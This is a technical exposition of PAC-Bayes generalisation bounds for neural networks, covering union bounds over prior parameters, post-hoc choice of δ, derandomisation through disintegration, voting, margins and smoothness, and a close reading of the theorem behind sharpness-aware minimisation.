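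The list can be infinite if later entries receive smaller shares of δ. Dziugaite and Roy allowed prior variances of 0.1 · exp(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gave the j-th a share of 6/(π²j²), so that the shares add up to 1. This adds 2 ln j + 0.5 to the ln(1/δ) term, or about 12 for the variance at which their optimisation started. They treated the variance as continuous during optimisation and rounded it to a listed value only when computing the final bound. This is valid because the theorem allows any method of finding Q. Neighbouring variances differ by 1 per cent, so for their network with 471,000 weights the rounding adds at most about 3 to a KL divergence of 5,144.

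Catoni's λ needs the same treatment, and Alquier proves that this again adds the logarithm of the grid's size. A grid of the whole numbers from 1 to 50,000 adds 10.8. If each value is instead e times the previous one, the grid has only 11 values and adds 2.4, but rounding λ down can then make the KL term up to e times as large. Steps of 5 per cent are a sensible compromise. They need about 220 values and add 5.4, which raises the limit by about 0.0003 when λ is near 20,000.

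*Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms* (2024) has a lemma for a parameter α that can take any value between 0 and 1. The lemma is in effect a grid over α with the rounding built in. It replaces δ with δα(1 − a), where a is a rounding factor fixed in advance. With a = 1/2 and α = 0.01, this adds about 5.3 to ln(1/δ).

Some theorems remove the problem. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) gives a bound that holds for all values of its free parameter at once. With the best value, the penalty is c + √( 2c · E_Q[L_S] ), where c is the sum of the KL divergence and a logarithmic term, divided by n. For 50,000 examples, a KL divergence of 1,000 and a perturbed training loss of 0.05, the bound on the risk is about 0.115, compared with 0.106 from the Langford–Seeger form and 0.150 from the square-root form.

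*When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) warns against silently taking the best value from a continuous range after seeing the data. Jiang and colleagues appear to do this in one group of bounds, where the noise grows with the size of each weight. They choose the prior variance that minimises the KL divergence for the trained weights. That variance depends on the distance from w0 to w, but the logarithmic term contains only the 10 that accounts for the search over noise levels. A second grid, for the prior variance, would fix this and add a few more units. It would hardly affect their comparison of networks, because the missing term is similar for all of them.

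### Fresh data and stable priors

A user who learns a radius continuously can either round it to a grid value or learn it on examples that the bound does not use. The second option also works for the prior's centre, as in the data-dependent priors of the previous section. The probability 1 − δ is then over the draw of the remaining examples, with those used to learn the radius or centre held fixed. The posterior may still depend on all the examples.

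*Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (2019) offers a way to choose the prior on the same examples as the bound. It requires the choice to be stable, meaning that replacing one training example changes the loss on any example by at most a small amount β. One term of the resulting bound is

(1 + 2βn) · √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.016 if β = 1/n but 0.55 if β = 0.001, so the condition is strict. It also excludes the earlier counterexample, because flipping one random label changes a memorising network's answer for that image, which makes β equal to 1.

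### The error from sampling weights

With a neural network, nobody can compute E_Q[L_S] exactly, because it is an average over infinitely many noisy copies of the weights. From the average over their N = 150,000 draws, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a limit on the exact one with a second inequality:

kl( sampled average ‖ E_Q[L_S] ) ≤ ln(2/δ′) / N

The resulting upper limit on E_Q[L_S] then goes into the Langford–Seeger bound. With δ = 0.025 for the training set and δ′ = 0.01 for the sampling, the total failure probability is at most 0.035, so the final bound holds with probability at least 0.965.

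The first of the two failure probabilities covers an unlucky training set, whose effect shrinks with more data, and the second covers unlucky random draws by the computer, whose effect shrinks with more computing time. With 150,000 draws, the allowance for sampling was only 0.001 to 0.002, but with 1,000 draws it would have been about 0.02, more than half of the measured test error. Treating the sampled average as exact gives a number that is usually a little too low and has no guarantee.

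Sampling many copies to estimate an average also differs from using a single draw as the model, which needs a separate bound.

### Before and after seeing the data

In one numerical example, Alquier considers 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples. The lowest error is 0.26, the penalty is just under 0.062, and he concludes that the risk is "smaller than 0.322 with probability at least 95%". This common wording is ambiguous, because once the training set is drawn, the risk is a fixed number that either is or is not below 0.322. The theorem describes the procedure. If many people drew training sets and computed limits this way, at least 95 per cent of them would get a true limit, a property statisticians call coverage. The theorem does not settle whether any of them should be 95 per cent confident in the one limit they have computed.

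There is a reasonable case for saying yes. Before the draw, the chance of getting a true limit was at least 95 per cent. If nothing in the data suggests an unusual sample, there is no obvious reason to change that figure, just as most people would still give even odds on a coin that has landed but is hidden. Someone who bet on every such limit at odds of 19 to 1 would not lose money on average. In *PAC-Bayesian inductive and transductive learning*, Catoni describes such bounds as the only way to be "quite (i.e. with probability 1 − ε) sure" of doing the right thing, where ε corresponds to δ. The inequalities are also loose, so the true failure rate is probably well below δ.

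The main objection is that people usually know something about the task. Imagine 1,000 classification tasks with two equally likely classes, of which 950 have random labels and 50 are learnable. At δ = 0.05, a valid method could give an error bound below one half on as many as 47 of the random tasks. If it also did so on 25 of the learnable tasks, about two thirds of these bounds would be false, even though its bounds held on at least 95 per cent of all tasks. This is possible because vacuous bounds are always true and so count towards the 95 per cent. Reporting only the impressive results can also make false bounds more common among those reported.

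The theorem holds for every data distribution D and doesn't assume a probability distribution over the possible choices of D. A degree of belief about the risk would also need such a distribution, so 1 − δ is not a posterior probability in the Bayesian sense. The names "prior" and "posterior" can mislead here because P is a distribution over weights.

The objection seems right in principle, but it is easy to deal with in practice. Reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million barely raised the limit in the earlier worked example. With the 1,000 tasks, it would cut the expected number of false limits on random tasks from 47 to less than 0.001. At that level, a false bound is far more likely to come from a mistake in the code or from examples that are not independent than from an unlucky draw. Held-out data can also provide separate evidence. The best reason to believe Dziugaite and Roy's limits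 is that the errors on 10,000 test images were far below them.

### Choosing δ after seeing the data

A user might also want to report the smallest δ for which the limit stays below some target. The ordinary theorem does not allow this, because δ must be fixed before seeing the data. Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, illustrates the problem with a simpler case, a statistical test. An analyst claims significance at the 1 per cent level whenever the p-value is at most 0.01, and otherwise uses the 5 per cent level. The analyst therefore claims significance every time the 1 per cent level is used. If the hypothesis under test is true, all these claims are errors, so the error rate at that level is 100 per cent instead of the stated 1 per cent.

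Koning proposes that the ratio of the actual error rate to the reported level be at most 1 on average. He finds that a stricter condition, which requires the error rate at each reported level to stay below that level, leaves no useful test. The analyst in the example has an average ratio of 1.8 and so fails both. The tests that meet Koning's condition are exactly those whose p-value is 1/E for some e-value E, a non-negative quantity with a mean of at most 1 when the hypothesis is true.

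A quantity of this kind already appears in the PAC-Bayes proof. Let M be Z divided by exp(λ²/8n). Its average over training sets is at most 1, and the bound can fail at level δ only if M is greater than 1/δ. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) relies on a one-line inequality for such cases: the indicator of the event E ≥ t, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, is at most E/t. Setting E = M and t = 1/δ, then dividing by δ, gives

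(1 if the bound fails at level δ, otherwise 0) / δ ≤ M

The right-hand side does not contain δ, so the inequality holds for any δ the user picks after training, and the left-hand side is at most 1 on average. Catoni's bound therefore permits a data-dependent δ in Koning's sense, provided λ stays fixed. The same step works for the Langford–Seeger form, which has no λ, because its proof also bounds the average of an exponential.

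Under this guarantee, the bounds reported with a given δ can fail at a rate higher than δ. Suppose a user reports δ = 0.01 on a tenth of training sets and δ = 0.05 on the rest. The guarantee allows the bounds reported with δ = 0.01 to fail on 1 per cent of all training sets, which is 10 per cent of the sets where the user reported that value.

Related work gives the same type of guarantee in other settings. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) uses it to let an analyst inspect the calibration data before choosing the level. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) defines confidence intervals this way and notes that they have the usual guarantee if the level does not depend on the data. Definitions that don't use the average ratio are also possible, as *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) acknowledges.

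*Exponential Stochastic Inequality* (Grünwald, Pérez-Ortiz and Mhammedi, 2023) develops a notation for inequalities based on averages of exponentials. A single such inequality bounds the average gap and, for each δ fixed in advance, also bounds the gap itself with probability 1 − δ. Combining two such inequalities directly gives a slightly tighter result than splitting δ between them with a union bound.

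### What "with high probability" leaves out

Papers often begin with an informal version of a theorem that holds "with high probability". The missing value of δ usually matters less than what is random and whether the statement covers weights that depend on the training set.

In *Rényi Sharpness*, Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025) propose a measure of sharpness based on how unevenly the curvature of the loss is spread across directions. They state in an informal proposition that, with high probability, the risk is at most the training loss on slightly altered inputs plus a constant C. Each altered input is the original plus a small, randomly rotated copy of itself.

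In the appendix, C is a term proportional to √( ln(1/ε) / 2n ), where ε is the failure probability. The proof assumes that perturbing the weights does not lower the risk, and it applies Hoeffding's inequality to a single set of weights. It therefore covers weights chosen before the training data are drawn, but not trained weights. With random labels, every set of weights has a risk of one half, so the assumption holds for the memorising network. Yet if the perturbations are small enough, the network still gives the memorised answers, and the supposed bound on its error is below 1 per cent.

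A second bound in the paper has the more familiar problem of a prior that depends on the training set, because the prior is uniform over a small neighbourhood of the trained weights. With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05, zero training loss and a small enough neighbourhood, the formula gives about 0.034 even for memorised labels.

A third bound avoids this by using a uniform prior over a large ball, which the user could fix in advance. Its informal version hides the KL divergence in another constant. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the ball's volume to the volume of the posterior's region, and it grows with the number of weights. If the ball is ten times as wide as the region in a typical direction, each weight adds about 2.3 to the divergence. For a layer with 100,000 weights and 50,000 examples, the penalty is about 1.5, which makes the bound vacuous. Zhang, Sun and Liu report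 correlations with test performance that do not depend on these proofs, but the bounds do not explain those correlations.

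## From randomly perturbed weights to the weights in use

A PAC-Bayes bound based on weight noise limits E[L_D(w + ε)], the average risk of noisy copies of a network, but most users deploy the network at w itself. Many papers on flatness close this gap with an assumption:

L_D(w) ≤ E[L_D(w + ε)]

If adding noise to the weights does not lower the risk on average, any upper bound on the average risk of the noisy copies is also an upper bound on the risk of the deployed network. The SAM paper assumes this condition for noise whose scale depends on its perturbation radius ρ. Replacing the assumption with a proof is called derandomisation.

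### When the condition holds

The condition always holds if the loss is a convex function of the weights, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The noise has mean zero, so the noisy weights average to w, and by Jensen's inequality the loss at w is at most the average loss over the noisy weights. The cross-entropy loss of logistic regression is convex in the weights, but the loss of a neural network generally is not.

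The convex argument needs a PAC-Bayes bound for unbounded losses, because a convex function that is bounded above for all possible weights must be constant, so no useful convex loss can stay between 0 and 1 everywhere. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, point out another weakness, which is that the resulting bound includes the average rise in training loss under noise, and this need not shrink as the number of examples grows.

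The condition also holds if w is a global minimum of the risk, because no perturbed weights have lower risk. At a local minimum it holds as long as the noise rarely reaches a region with lower risk. If the risk is smooth and the noise is very small, the average change in risk is proportional to the sum of the curvatures, so the condition only requires that sum to be positive.

But the training data cannot confirm the condition directly. Because training minimises the training loss, adding noise to the trained weights nearly always raises that loss. The risk may behave quite differently. For example, if a network has memorised some wrong labels using finely tuned weights, a little noise could disrupt the memorised answers and improve its predictions on new data.

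Held-out data can test the condition, but they can also bound the deployed network's risk directly, which makes the condition unnecessary. With 10,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the risk at about 1.2 percentage points above the held-out error, with no assumption about noise.

### A counterexample in one dimension

Suppose a model has a single weight. Its risk is 0.5 within a distance of 0.005 from the trained value w, and 0.1 everywhere else. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 lands inside the bad interval about 4 per cent of the time, so the average risk of the noisy copies is

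0.1 + 0.4 × 0.04 ≈ 0.116

A PAC-Bayes bound of 0.14 would be correct for the noisy copies, while the deployed model would be wrong half the time.

Smaller noise brings the average closer to the risk at w but increases the penalty. The values in the table are for 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05, and a weight that training moved a distance of 1.

| Noise scale σ | Average risk of noisy copies | Risk at w | KL divergence | Square-root penalty |
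|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.253 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 500,000 | 2.24 |

In this example the training error at w would probably be near 0.5 as well, so the user could see that something was wrong. A large network that has memorised its training examples may have a low training error even when its error on new data is high, so the user may not notice the problem.

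With many weights, the noisy copies contain even less information about the centre, w. For the small Inception network with σ = 0.01, nearly all of them lie about 12.8 from w. The risk could be 0.5 throughout a ball of radius 12 around w without visibly affecting the average. Real networks probably behave much better than this, because noise large enough to matter usually makes their predictions worse. This has been observed in networks, but the PAC-Bayes theorem does not imply it.

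### Keeping the noise

The simplest solution is to deploy the randomised predictor itself. This needs no new mathematics, because Dziugaite and Roy's bounds already apply to it. One drawback is lower accuracy, as seen in the higher training error of their noisy networks.

The other drawback is that the same input can receive different answers on different occasions. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, give the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient needs a single, consistent answer. They add that random predictions could make it harder to see how a model reaches its decisions, which matters when people check it for fairness.

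### Drawing the noise once

A user can avoid inconsistent answers by drawing one noisy copy and keeping it. Disintegrated bounds cover this copy, which ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds do not. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote*, restate a version that Omar Rivasplata and colleagues proved in 2020. Let v = w + ε be the weights drawn from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the training set and the draw,

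kl( L_S(v) ‖ L_D(v) ) ≤ ( ln( q(v)/p(v) ) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

This is the Langford–Seeger bound with the averages over Q removed, including the one in the KL divergence.

The change loosens the bound only slightly for Gaussian noise with equal scales. The log-ratio then equals the KL divergence plus a random term with mean zero and standard deviation √(2KL). In the earlier worked example, where the KL divergence was 1,000, the new penalty is typically 1,000 plus or minus 45. Even a draw two standard deviations above the mean raises the square-root penalty only from 0.100 to 0.105.

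Paul Viallard and colleagues proved a version whose penalty does not depend on the particular draw. It replaces the log-ratio with the Rényi divergence, another measure of how far Q lies from P, with an adjustable order α > 1. For Gaussians with equal scales, this is α times the KL divergence, so α = 2 doubles the main part of the penalty. Values of α close to 1 avoid this but increase another term, (2α − 1)/(α − 1) · ln(2/δ). With a KL divergence of 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the best α is about 1.06, and the two terms add up to about 1,130. Like Catoni's λ, α must be fixed in advance or be chosen from a grid. Bastian and colleagues note that the log-ratio can give a tighter limit for a lucky draw, while the Rényi version is usually easier to minimise during training.

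Both versions change what the failure probability covers. The ordinary theorem holds for all posteriors at once, but these versions require the rule that turns a training set into a posterior to be fixed beforehand. That rule may include training a hundred networks and choosing one posterior, provided the choice comes before drawing weights from it. A user who draws ten copies of the weights and keeps the best one must give each a failure probability of δ/10, which adds 2.3 to the logarithmic term in the first version.

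The guarantee applies to the randomly drawn weights v, not to w, the centre of the distribution. In the counterexample, a draw misses the bad interval 96 per cent of the time, but w is always inside it. Leblanc and Germain object that the user gets a randomly drawn model instead of a chosen one. For a neural network, this still seems the easiest repair if the user can accept the loss of accuracy from the noise. Leblanc and Germain also include in this family a 2025 result by Eugenio Clerico and colleagues on models trained by gradient descent.

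### Voting over many models

Another way to get consistent predictions is to let many models vote. Leblanc and Germain start from an exact relation between the average risk under Q and the risk of any single model h. Let e₀ be the average error of models drawn from Q on the examples that h gets right, and e₁ their average error on the examples that h gets wrong. Then

E_Q[L_D] = (1 − L_D(h)) · e₀ + L_D(h) · e₁

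Provided e₀ and e₁ differ, solving for the risk of h gives

L_D(h) = ( E_Q[L_D] − e₀ ) / ( e₁ − e₀ )

In the counterexample, suppose the copies outside the bad interval are wrong equally often on both groups of examples. Then e₀ is about 0.096 and e₁ is about 0.136. They differ by only 0.04, so a small error in estimating either one would change the result greatly. The formula is useful only if there is a reason e₁ must be large.

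A majority vote provides such a reason, because it can be wrong only if at least half the voting weight is on wrong predictions, so e₁ is at least 0.5. Since e₀ cannot be negative, the risk of the vote is at most twice the average risk. In the counterexample, a vote over the noisy copies would therefore have a risk of at most about 0.23, even though the model at w has a risk of 0.5.

The factor of two can often be reduced. If three voters have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the group with the least weight that can still outvote the rest has a weight of 0.6, so the factor falls from 2 to 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Finding this group is a version of the partition problem, which asks how evenly a set of numbers can be divided into two groups. The problem is hard in general when there are many voters, but Leblanc and Germain use existing algorithms to solve it for votes of practical size.

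They tested the resulting bound on twelve datasets, using simple threshold rules as voters for the two-class tasks and random forests of 200 trees for the others. It was at least as good as each of the five alternatives on every dataset. Four of the results, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Factor-two bound | Test error of that vote | Partition bound | Test error of that vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
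| Adult | 46.9 | 22.2 | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| Sensor | 16.8 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 40.7 | 17.1 | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| MNIST | 26.9 | 8.0 | 23.6 | 22.6 |

On MNIST, the tighter bound came with almost three times the test error. The bound improves when the weights are hard to divide evenly, so after training the method moves weight from the voters with the least to those with the most. This works against the main benefit of voting, that the errors of many different models cancel out. Another way of distributing the weights gave an MNIST test error of 4.3 per cent, but its bound was 31.3 per cent.

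Bastian and colleagues avoid the factor of two by drawing the voting weights at random once and applying a disintegrated bound to the resulting vote. *On Margins and Generalisation for Voting Classifiers* (Biggs, Zantedeschi and Guedj, 2022) uses margins to obtain bounds for deterministic votes.

For neural networks, a vote over noisy copies would require running the network many times for each prediction, and it would be a different model from the network at w. Leblanc and Germain leave extending their method from votes to neural networks for future work.

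### Margins

Margin arguments apply to the network at w. A classifier gives each class a score, and its margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The classifier makes a mistake when the margin is zero or negative. The margin loss at level γ counts these mistakes and also correct answers whose margin is at most γ.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, require that with probability at least one half, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4, for every possible input. The argument then uses only the noisy copies that meet this requirement. If each score changes by less than γ/4, the difference between two scores changes by less than γ/2, and the proof has three steps:

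1. If the deployed network is wrong on a new example, every such noisy copy has a margin below γ/2 on that example. The risk of the deployed network is therefore at most the average margin loss of the copies at level γ/2.
2. A PAC-Bayes bound limits that average using the same margin loss on the training data.
3. If a copy has a margin of at most γ/2 on a training example, the deployed network has a margin below γ there. The training loss of the copies is therefore at most the deployed network's own margin loss at level γ.

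The result, with L_{S,γ}(w) for the margin loss on the training data, is

L_D(w) ≤ L_{S,γ}(w) + 4√( ( KL + ln(6n/δ) ) / (n − 1) )

This excludes the counterexample. If tiny changes in the weights can correct 40 per cent of the answers, either the scores change a lot, which violates the requirement, or the margins are small, which raises the margin loss.

The constants are worse than before. With 50,000 examples and a KL divergence of 1,000, the penalty is about 0.57 instead of 0.10. A more serious problem is that the noise must be small enough for the worst possible input. Neyshabur and colleagues calculate how small from the spectral norm of each layer, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. If all d layers have spectral norm β and at most h units, and inputs have length at most B, they use

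σ = γ / ( 42 · d · B · β^(d−1) · √( h ln(4hd) ) )

For three layers of 600 units with β = 1, inputs of length 1 and a margin of 1, the noise scale is about 0.0001. This margin is generous because the scores cannot exceed 1. The squared length of the weight vector is at least 3 here, so with a prior centred on zero the KL divergence is at least 127 million and the penalty is over 200. The paper acknowledges that Dziugaite and Roy's numerical bounds are much tighter. It was meant to show how the generalisation gap might depend on the norms of the layers.

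σ depends on the trained weights through β, so the proof takes a union bound over a grid of values. With three layers and 50,000 examples, about 18 values are enough, which adds only about 2.9 to the logarithmic term.

Banerjee, Chen and Zhou (2020), in *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds*, avoid the product of spectral norms. They study networks with ReLU activations, which set negative numbers to zero and leave positive ones unchanged. For any one input, such a network behaves like a linear network made up of the active connections, and this is much easier to analyse. Their bound includes the squared distance from the starting weights divided by σ², and a term they call effective curvature:

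the sum over all weights of ln( max(H_j, 1/σ²) · σ² )

Here H_j is the curvature of the training loss in the direction of weight j. If σ² = 0.002, a weight with curvature below 500 contributes nothing, and one with curvature 5,000 contributes about 2.3. In their experiments, only a few weights exceeded the threshold. If each weight can have its own noise scale, weights that have barely moved can have small noise and high curvature, but weights that have moved far need large noise and therefore low curvature.

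In the experiments, this bound rose with the share of random labels even though the training error stayed at zero, and it fell as the training set grew. It contains a term of the form c₀ · exp(−min(c₂γ², c₁γ)), which accounts for the chance that noise changes the margin by a lot. As Lemire Paquin and colleagues point out, this term does not shrink with more data, so the bound stays somewhat loose at any fixed margin.

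*On Margins and Derandomisation in PAC-Bayes* (Biggs and Guedj, 2021) gives a general derandomisation method that works whenever the random predictions stay close to some fixed value. One application is a network with a single hidden layer and erf activation. Erf is an S-shaped function that also gives the average output of a unit that has noisy weights and outputs only −1 or +1, so the network without noise is already an average over random networks.

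Lemire Paquin and colleagues derive an explicit version of the bound in which the penalty grows with 1/γ², where γ is the margin level. With ten classes, 50,000 examples and output weights of equal size, the output weights alone contribute about 0.10 to the limit on the kl divergence at the largest γ the theorem allows. At a tenth of that γ, they contribute about 10, which makes the bound vacuous.

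### Smoothness and the Jensen gap

The method of Lemire Paquin and colleagues measures the error that comes from ignoring the difference between w and its noisy copies. They define the Jensen gap as the loss at w minus the average loss of the noisy copies:

J_D = L_D(w) − E[L_D(w + ε)]

J_S = L_S(w) − E[L_S(w + ε)]

The condition at the start of this section is the same as J_D ≤ 0. We can compute J_S from the training data, apart from sampling error, but not J_D. Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives an exact decomposition:

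L_D(w) − L_S(w) = ( E[L_D(w + ε)] − E[L_S(w + ε)] ) + ( J_D − J_S )

The first bracket is the generalisation gap of the noisy copies, which PAC-Bayes bounds. The second is the change in that gap when the noise is removed. To see how large the second can be, suppose the model in the counterexample has zero training error inside the bad interval and a training error of 0.1 outside it. The generalisation gap at w is then 0.5, of which only 0.02 comes from the noisy copies and 0.48 from the Jensen gaps.

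The second bracket is itself a difference between an average on new data and an average on the training data. It therefore needs its own generalisation bound, which must hold for all the weights that training might choose. Lemire Paquin and colleagues derive one from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random signs. For a loss between 0 and 1, the result is

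L_D(w) ≤ L_S(w) + PAC-Bayes penalty + 2√π · (Rσ/√n) · √( b²G + a²H ) + 8σ²B · √( 2 ln(8/δ) / n )

It needs several smoothness assumptions:

- The loss changes by at most a times the change in the network's scores, and its slope by at most b times that change. The method therefore needs a smooth substitute for classification error.
- The scores are twice continuously differentiable in the weights, which excludes ReLU networks.
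- The weights lie in a ball of radius R around zero.
- G and H are finite limits on how sensitive and how curved the scores are as functions of the weights, averaged over the training inputs and the noise.
- For every possible example and all weights in the ball, the size of the Jensen gap is at most σ²B.

The counterexample violates these assumptions because its risk jumps at the edge of the interval. A smoothed version would satisfy them, but G and H would be enormous. All the added terms shrink like 1/√n, unlike the leftover term in the bound of Banerjee and colleagues. The bound can also use the same loss function as training, whereas a margin loss has no useful gradient.

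G and H must cover the whole ball, so a flat solution does not reduce these measures of flatness if the ball also contains sharp solutions. A smaller noise scale σ reduces the new terms but increases the KL divergence.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared their bound with that of Biggs and Guedj on erf networks trained on MNIST. Both bounds equal 1 at the real sample size, which makes them vacuous, so the researchers compared them at fictitious sample sizes of up to 100 billion examples, more than a million times the size of MNIST. They also replaced the limits over the whole ball with the largest values seen during training, so the figures for their own bound are optimistic estimates rather than certified limits.

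The comparison is therefore mainly informative about how the bounds grow with the width of the network. The fitted trends imply the following changes each time the width doubles:

| Quantity | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin bound | +69% | +37% |
| Smoothness bound | +21% | +30% |
| Test error | −3% | −7% |

The smoothness bound grew more slowly with width than the other bound, by a large margin at one learning rate and a small one at the other. Both bounds still grew, even though wider networks made slightly fewer errors. With the noise scale fixed, the part of the smoothness bound that contains G and H grew more slowly than the rest, which suggests that measuring sensitivity on the data helps.

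Changing the batch size had almost no effect on the test error. At the lower learning rate, larger batches reduced the margin bound and slightly increased the smoothness bound, possibly because the flatness measures can rise with batch size. At the higher rate, larger batches reduced both bounds.

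## The bound behind sharpness-aware minimisation

The theorem behind SAM gets from noisy weights to fixed ones in the simplest way, by assuming that noise does not lower the risk. Pierre Foret and colleagues published it alongside the training method in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. The method cut the test error of a WideResNet, an image classifier with about 36.5 million weights, from 18.8 to 16.5 per cent on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. But for a network of this size, the theorem's upper limit on the error rate is typically around 100, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

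### The objective and the algorithm

SAM looks for weights w that minimise

( maximum of L_S(w + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ ) + λ‖w‖²

The last term is ordinary weight decay, and λ sets its strength. Finding the exact maximum would be far too slow, so SAM uses the fact that over a short distance the loss rises fastest along its gradient, the vector of slopes for all the weights. Each update has four steps:

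1. Draw a batch of training examples and compute the gradient g of its loss at w.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient of the same batch's loss at this new point.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary training step using the gradient from the uphill point.

Suppose the loss is ½(10x² + y²) and the current weights are x = 0.1 and y = 1. The gradient is (1, 1), so ordinary gradient descent changes both weights equally. With ρ = 0.1, SAM first moves uphill to about (0.17, 1.07), where the gradient is about (1.71, 1.07). SAM therefore reduces x, the weight with the higher curvature, faster than y.

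Each update needs two gradient computations instead of one. An exact derivative of the objective would also account for how the uphill point moves when w changes, but Foret and colleagues leave this part out because it involves second derivatives. When they included it in one experiment, the test error got worse, and they could not explain why.

### The theorem

Fix the radius ρ before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set,

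L_D(w) ≤ max of L_S(w + ε) over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ + √( ( k ln( 1 + (‖w‖²/ρ²)(1 + √(ln n / k))² ) + 4 ln(n/δ) + 8 ln(6n + 3k) ) / (n − 1) )

The published statement abbreviates the last logarithm, which comes from the proof. The theorem assumes that

L_D(w) ≤ E[ L_D(w + ε) ], where each entry of ε has the distribution N(0, ρ)

The second number in the paper's notation is a standard deviation, so every weight gets Gaussian noise of scale ρ. Foret and colleagues expect the condition to hold in practice for the final solution, but not for every w.

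### The proof

The posterior is Gaussian noise of scale σ around the trained weights. The prior is Gaussian noise around zero with its own scale, σ_P, which gives

KL = ½ · ( (kσ² + ‖w‖²)/σ_P² − k + k ln(σ_P²/σ²) )

This is smallest when σ_P² = σ² + ‖w‖²/k. That value depends on the trained weights, so the proof instead uses a preset list of variances and splits δ among them as Dziugaite and Roy did. Neighbouring variances differ by a factor of exp(1/k), so rounding to the list adds at most ½ to the KL divergence:

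KL ≤ ½ · ( 1 + k ln( 1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ²) ) )

If the prior and posterior had the same noise scale σ, the KL divergence would be ‖w‖²/(2σ²). A wider prior replaces this quadratic term with a logarithmic one, which is much smaller when the weights are far from zero. However, every weight then adds to the KL divergence, even if training never moved it, because the posterior is narrower than the prior.

McAllester's theorem then gives a bound for the randomised predictor:

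E[L_D(w + ε)] ≤ E[L_S(w + ε)] + √( ( ¼k ln(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ²)) + ¼ + ln(n/δ) + 2 ln(6n + 3k) ) / (n − 1) )

Up to here the proof has not used the condition about noise and risk. It also has not used the worst-case loss, which enters through the length of the noise. By a standard tail bound for sums of squared Gaussians,

‖ε‖ ≤ σ(√k + √(ln n)) with probability at least 1 − 1/√n

The proof chooses σ so that the right-hand side equals ρ. A draw inside the ball of radius ρ has a training loss no higher than the worst loss in the ball, and a draw outside it has a loss of at most 1. Hence

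E[L_S(w + ε)] ≤ (1 − 1/√n) · (worst loss in the ball) + 1/√n

Finally, the assumed condition puts L_D(w) on the left-hand side, and doubling the square root makes room for the extra 1/√n.

The probability 1 − 1/√n is over the noise, with the training set held fixed. For 50,000 examples, 1/√n is about 0.0045, but the theorem's failure probability is still δ, not δ + 0.0045. The last inequality compares an average with a maximum, and it holds for every training set because it assigns a loss of 1 to draws outside the ball.

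Replacing the average with the maximum can only loosen the bound, apart from the small 1/√n correction. It also makes the bound harder to evaluate, because we can estimate the average by sampling but cannot feasibly compute the true maximum over millions of dimensions.

### Two noise scales under one symbol

In the theorem, ρ stands for two different things. It is the radius of the ball, and in the condition it is also the noise scale on each weight. The proof needs the condition at a different scale:

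σ = ρ / (√k + √(ln n))

For the WideResNet with 50,000 examples and ρ = 0.05, the default that Foret and colleagues recommend, the two versions compare as follows:

| Version of the condition | Noise scale on each weight | Typical length of the whole change |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.05 | 302 |
| As the proof needs it | 0.0000083 | 0.05 |

The scales differ by a factor of about 6,000. The mismatch probably arose because the proof first sets the posterior's noise scale to ρ and later switches to the smaller value.

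The condition can hold at one noise scale and fail at the other. If the trained weight vector has a length of 50, noise of length 302 would swamp it and probably reduce the network to guessing, so the printed condition holds for almost any network that has learned something. The same network might still improve under noise of length 0.05, say from a risk of 0.0400 to 0.0399, which would violate the condition the proof needs. Conversely, a network in a small dip within a region of high risk could get worse under tiny noise and better under large noise, satisfying the condition the proof needs but violating the printed one.

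The practical harm is probably small. If the risk is a smooth function of the weights, noise with σ = 0.0000083 changes it by about σ²/2 times the sum of its curvatures. Even a sum of minus one million would lower the risk by only about 0.00003. A careful version of the theorem could state the condition at the smaller scale, or add this change as an extra term.

Luo, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, avoid the mismatch by using the same σ in the condition and in the bound. They also replace the perturbed training loss with an expansion around w:

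L_S(w) + (kσ²/2) · λ₁ + (C/6) · k³σ³

Here λ₁ is the largest curvature of the training loss and C bounds its third derivatives. If kσ² is 0.0025, matching a radius of 0.05, the curvature term is 0.03 for λ₁ = 24 and about 0.001 for λ₁ = 1. Foret and colleagues measured roughly these curvatures for a similar network trained without and with SAM, respectively. The remainder is less reassuring, at about 4.6 million times C.

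One can also keep the noise in the guarantee, as *Rethinking Sharpness-Aware Minimization as Variational Inference* (2022) does for a variant of SAM. It bounds the average risk of the noisy network by the worst training loss in an ellipsoid, so it needs no condition on the risk at w. The bound's penalty still grows with the square root of the number of weights.

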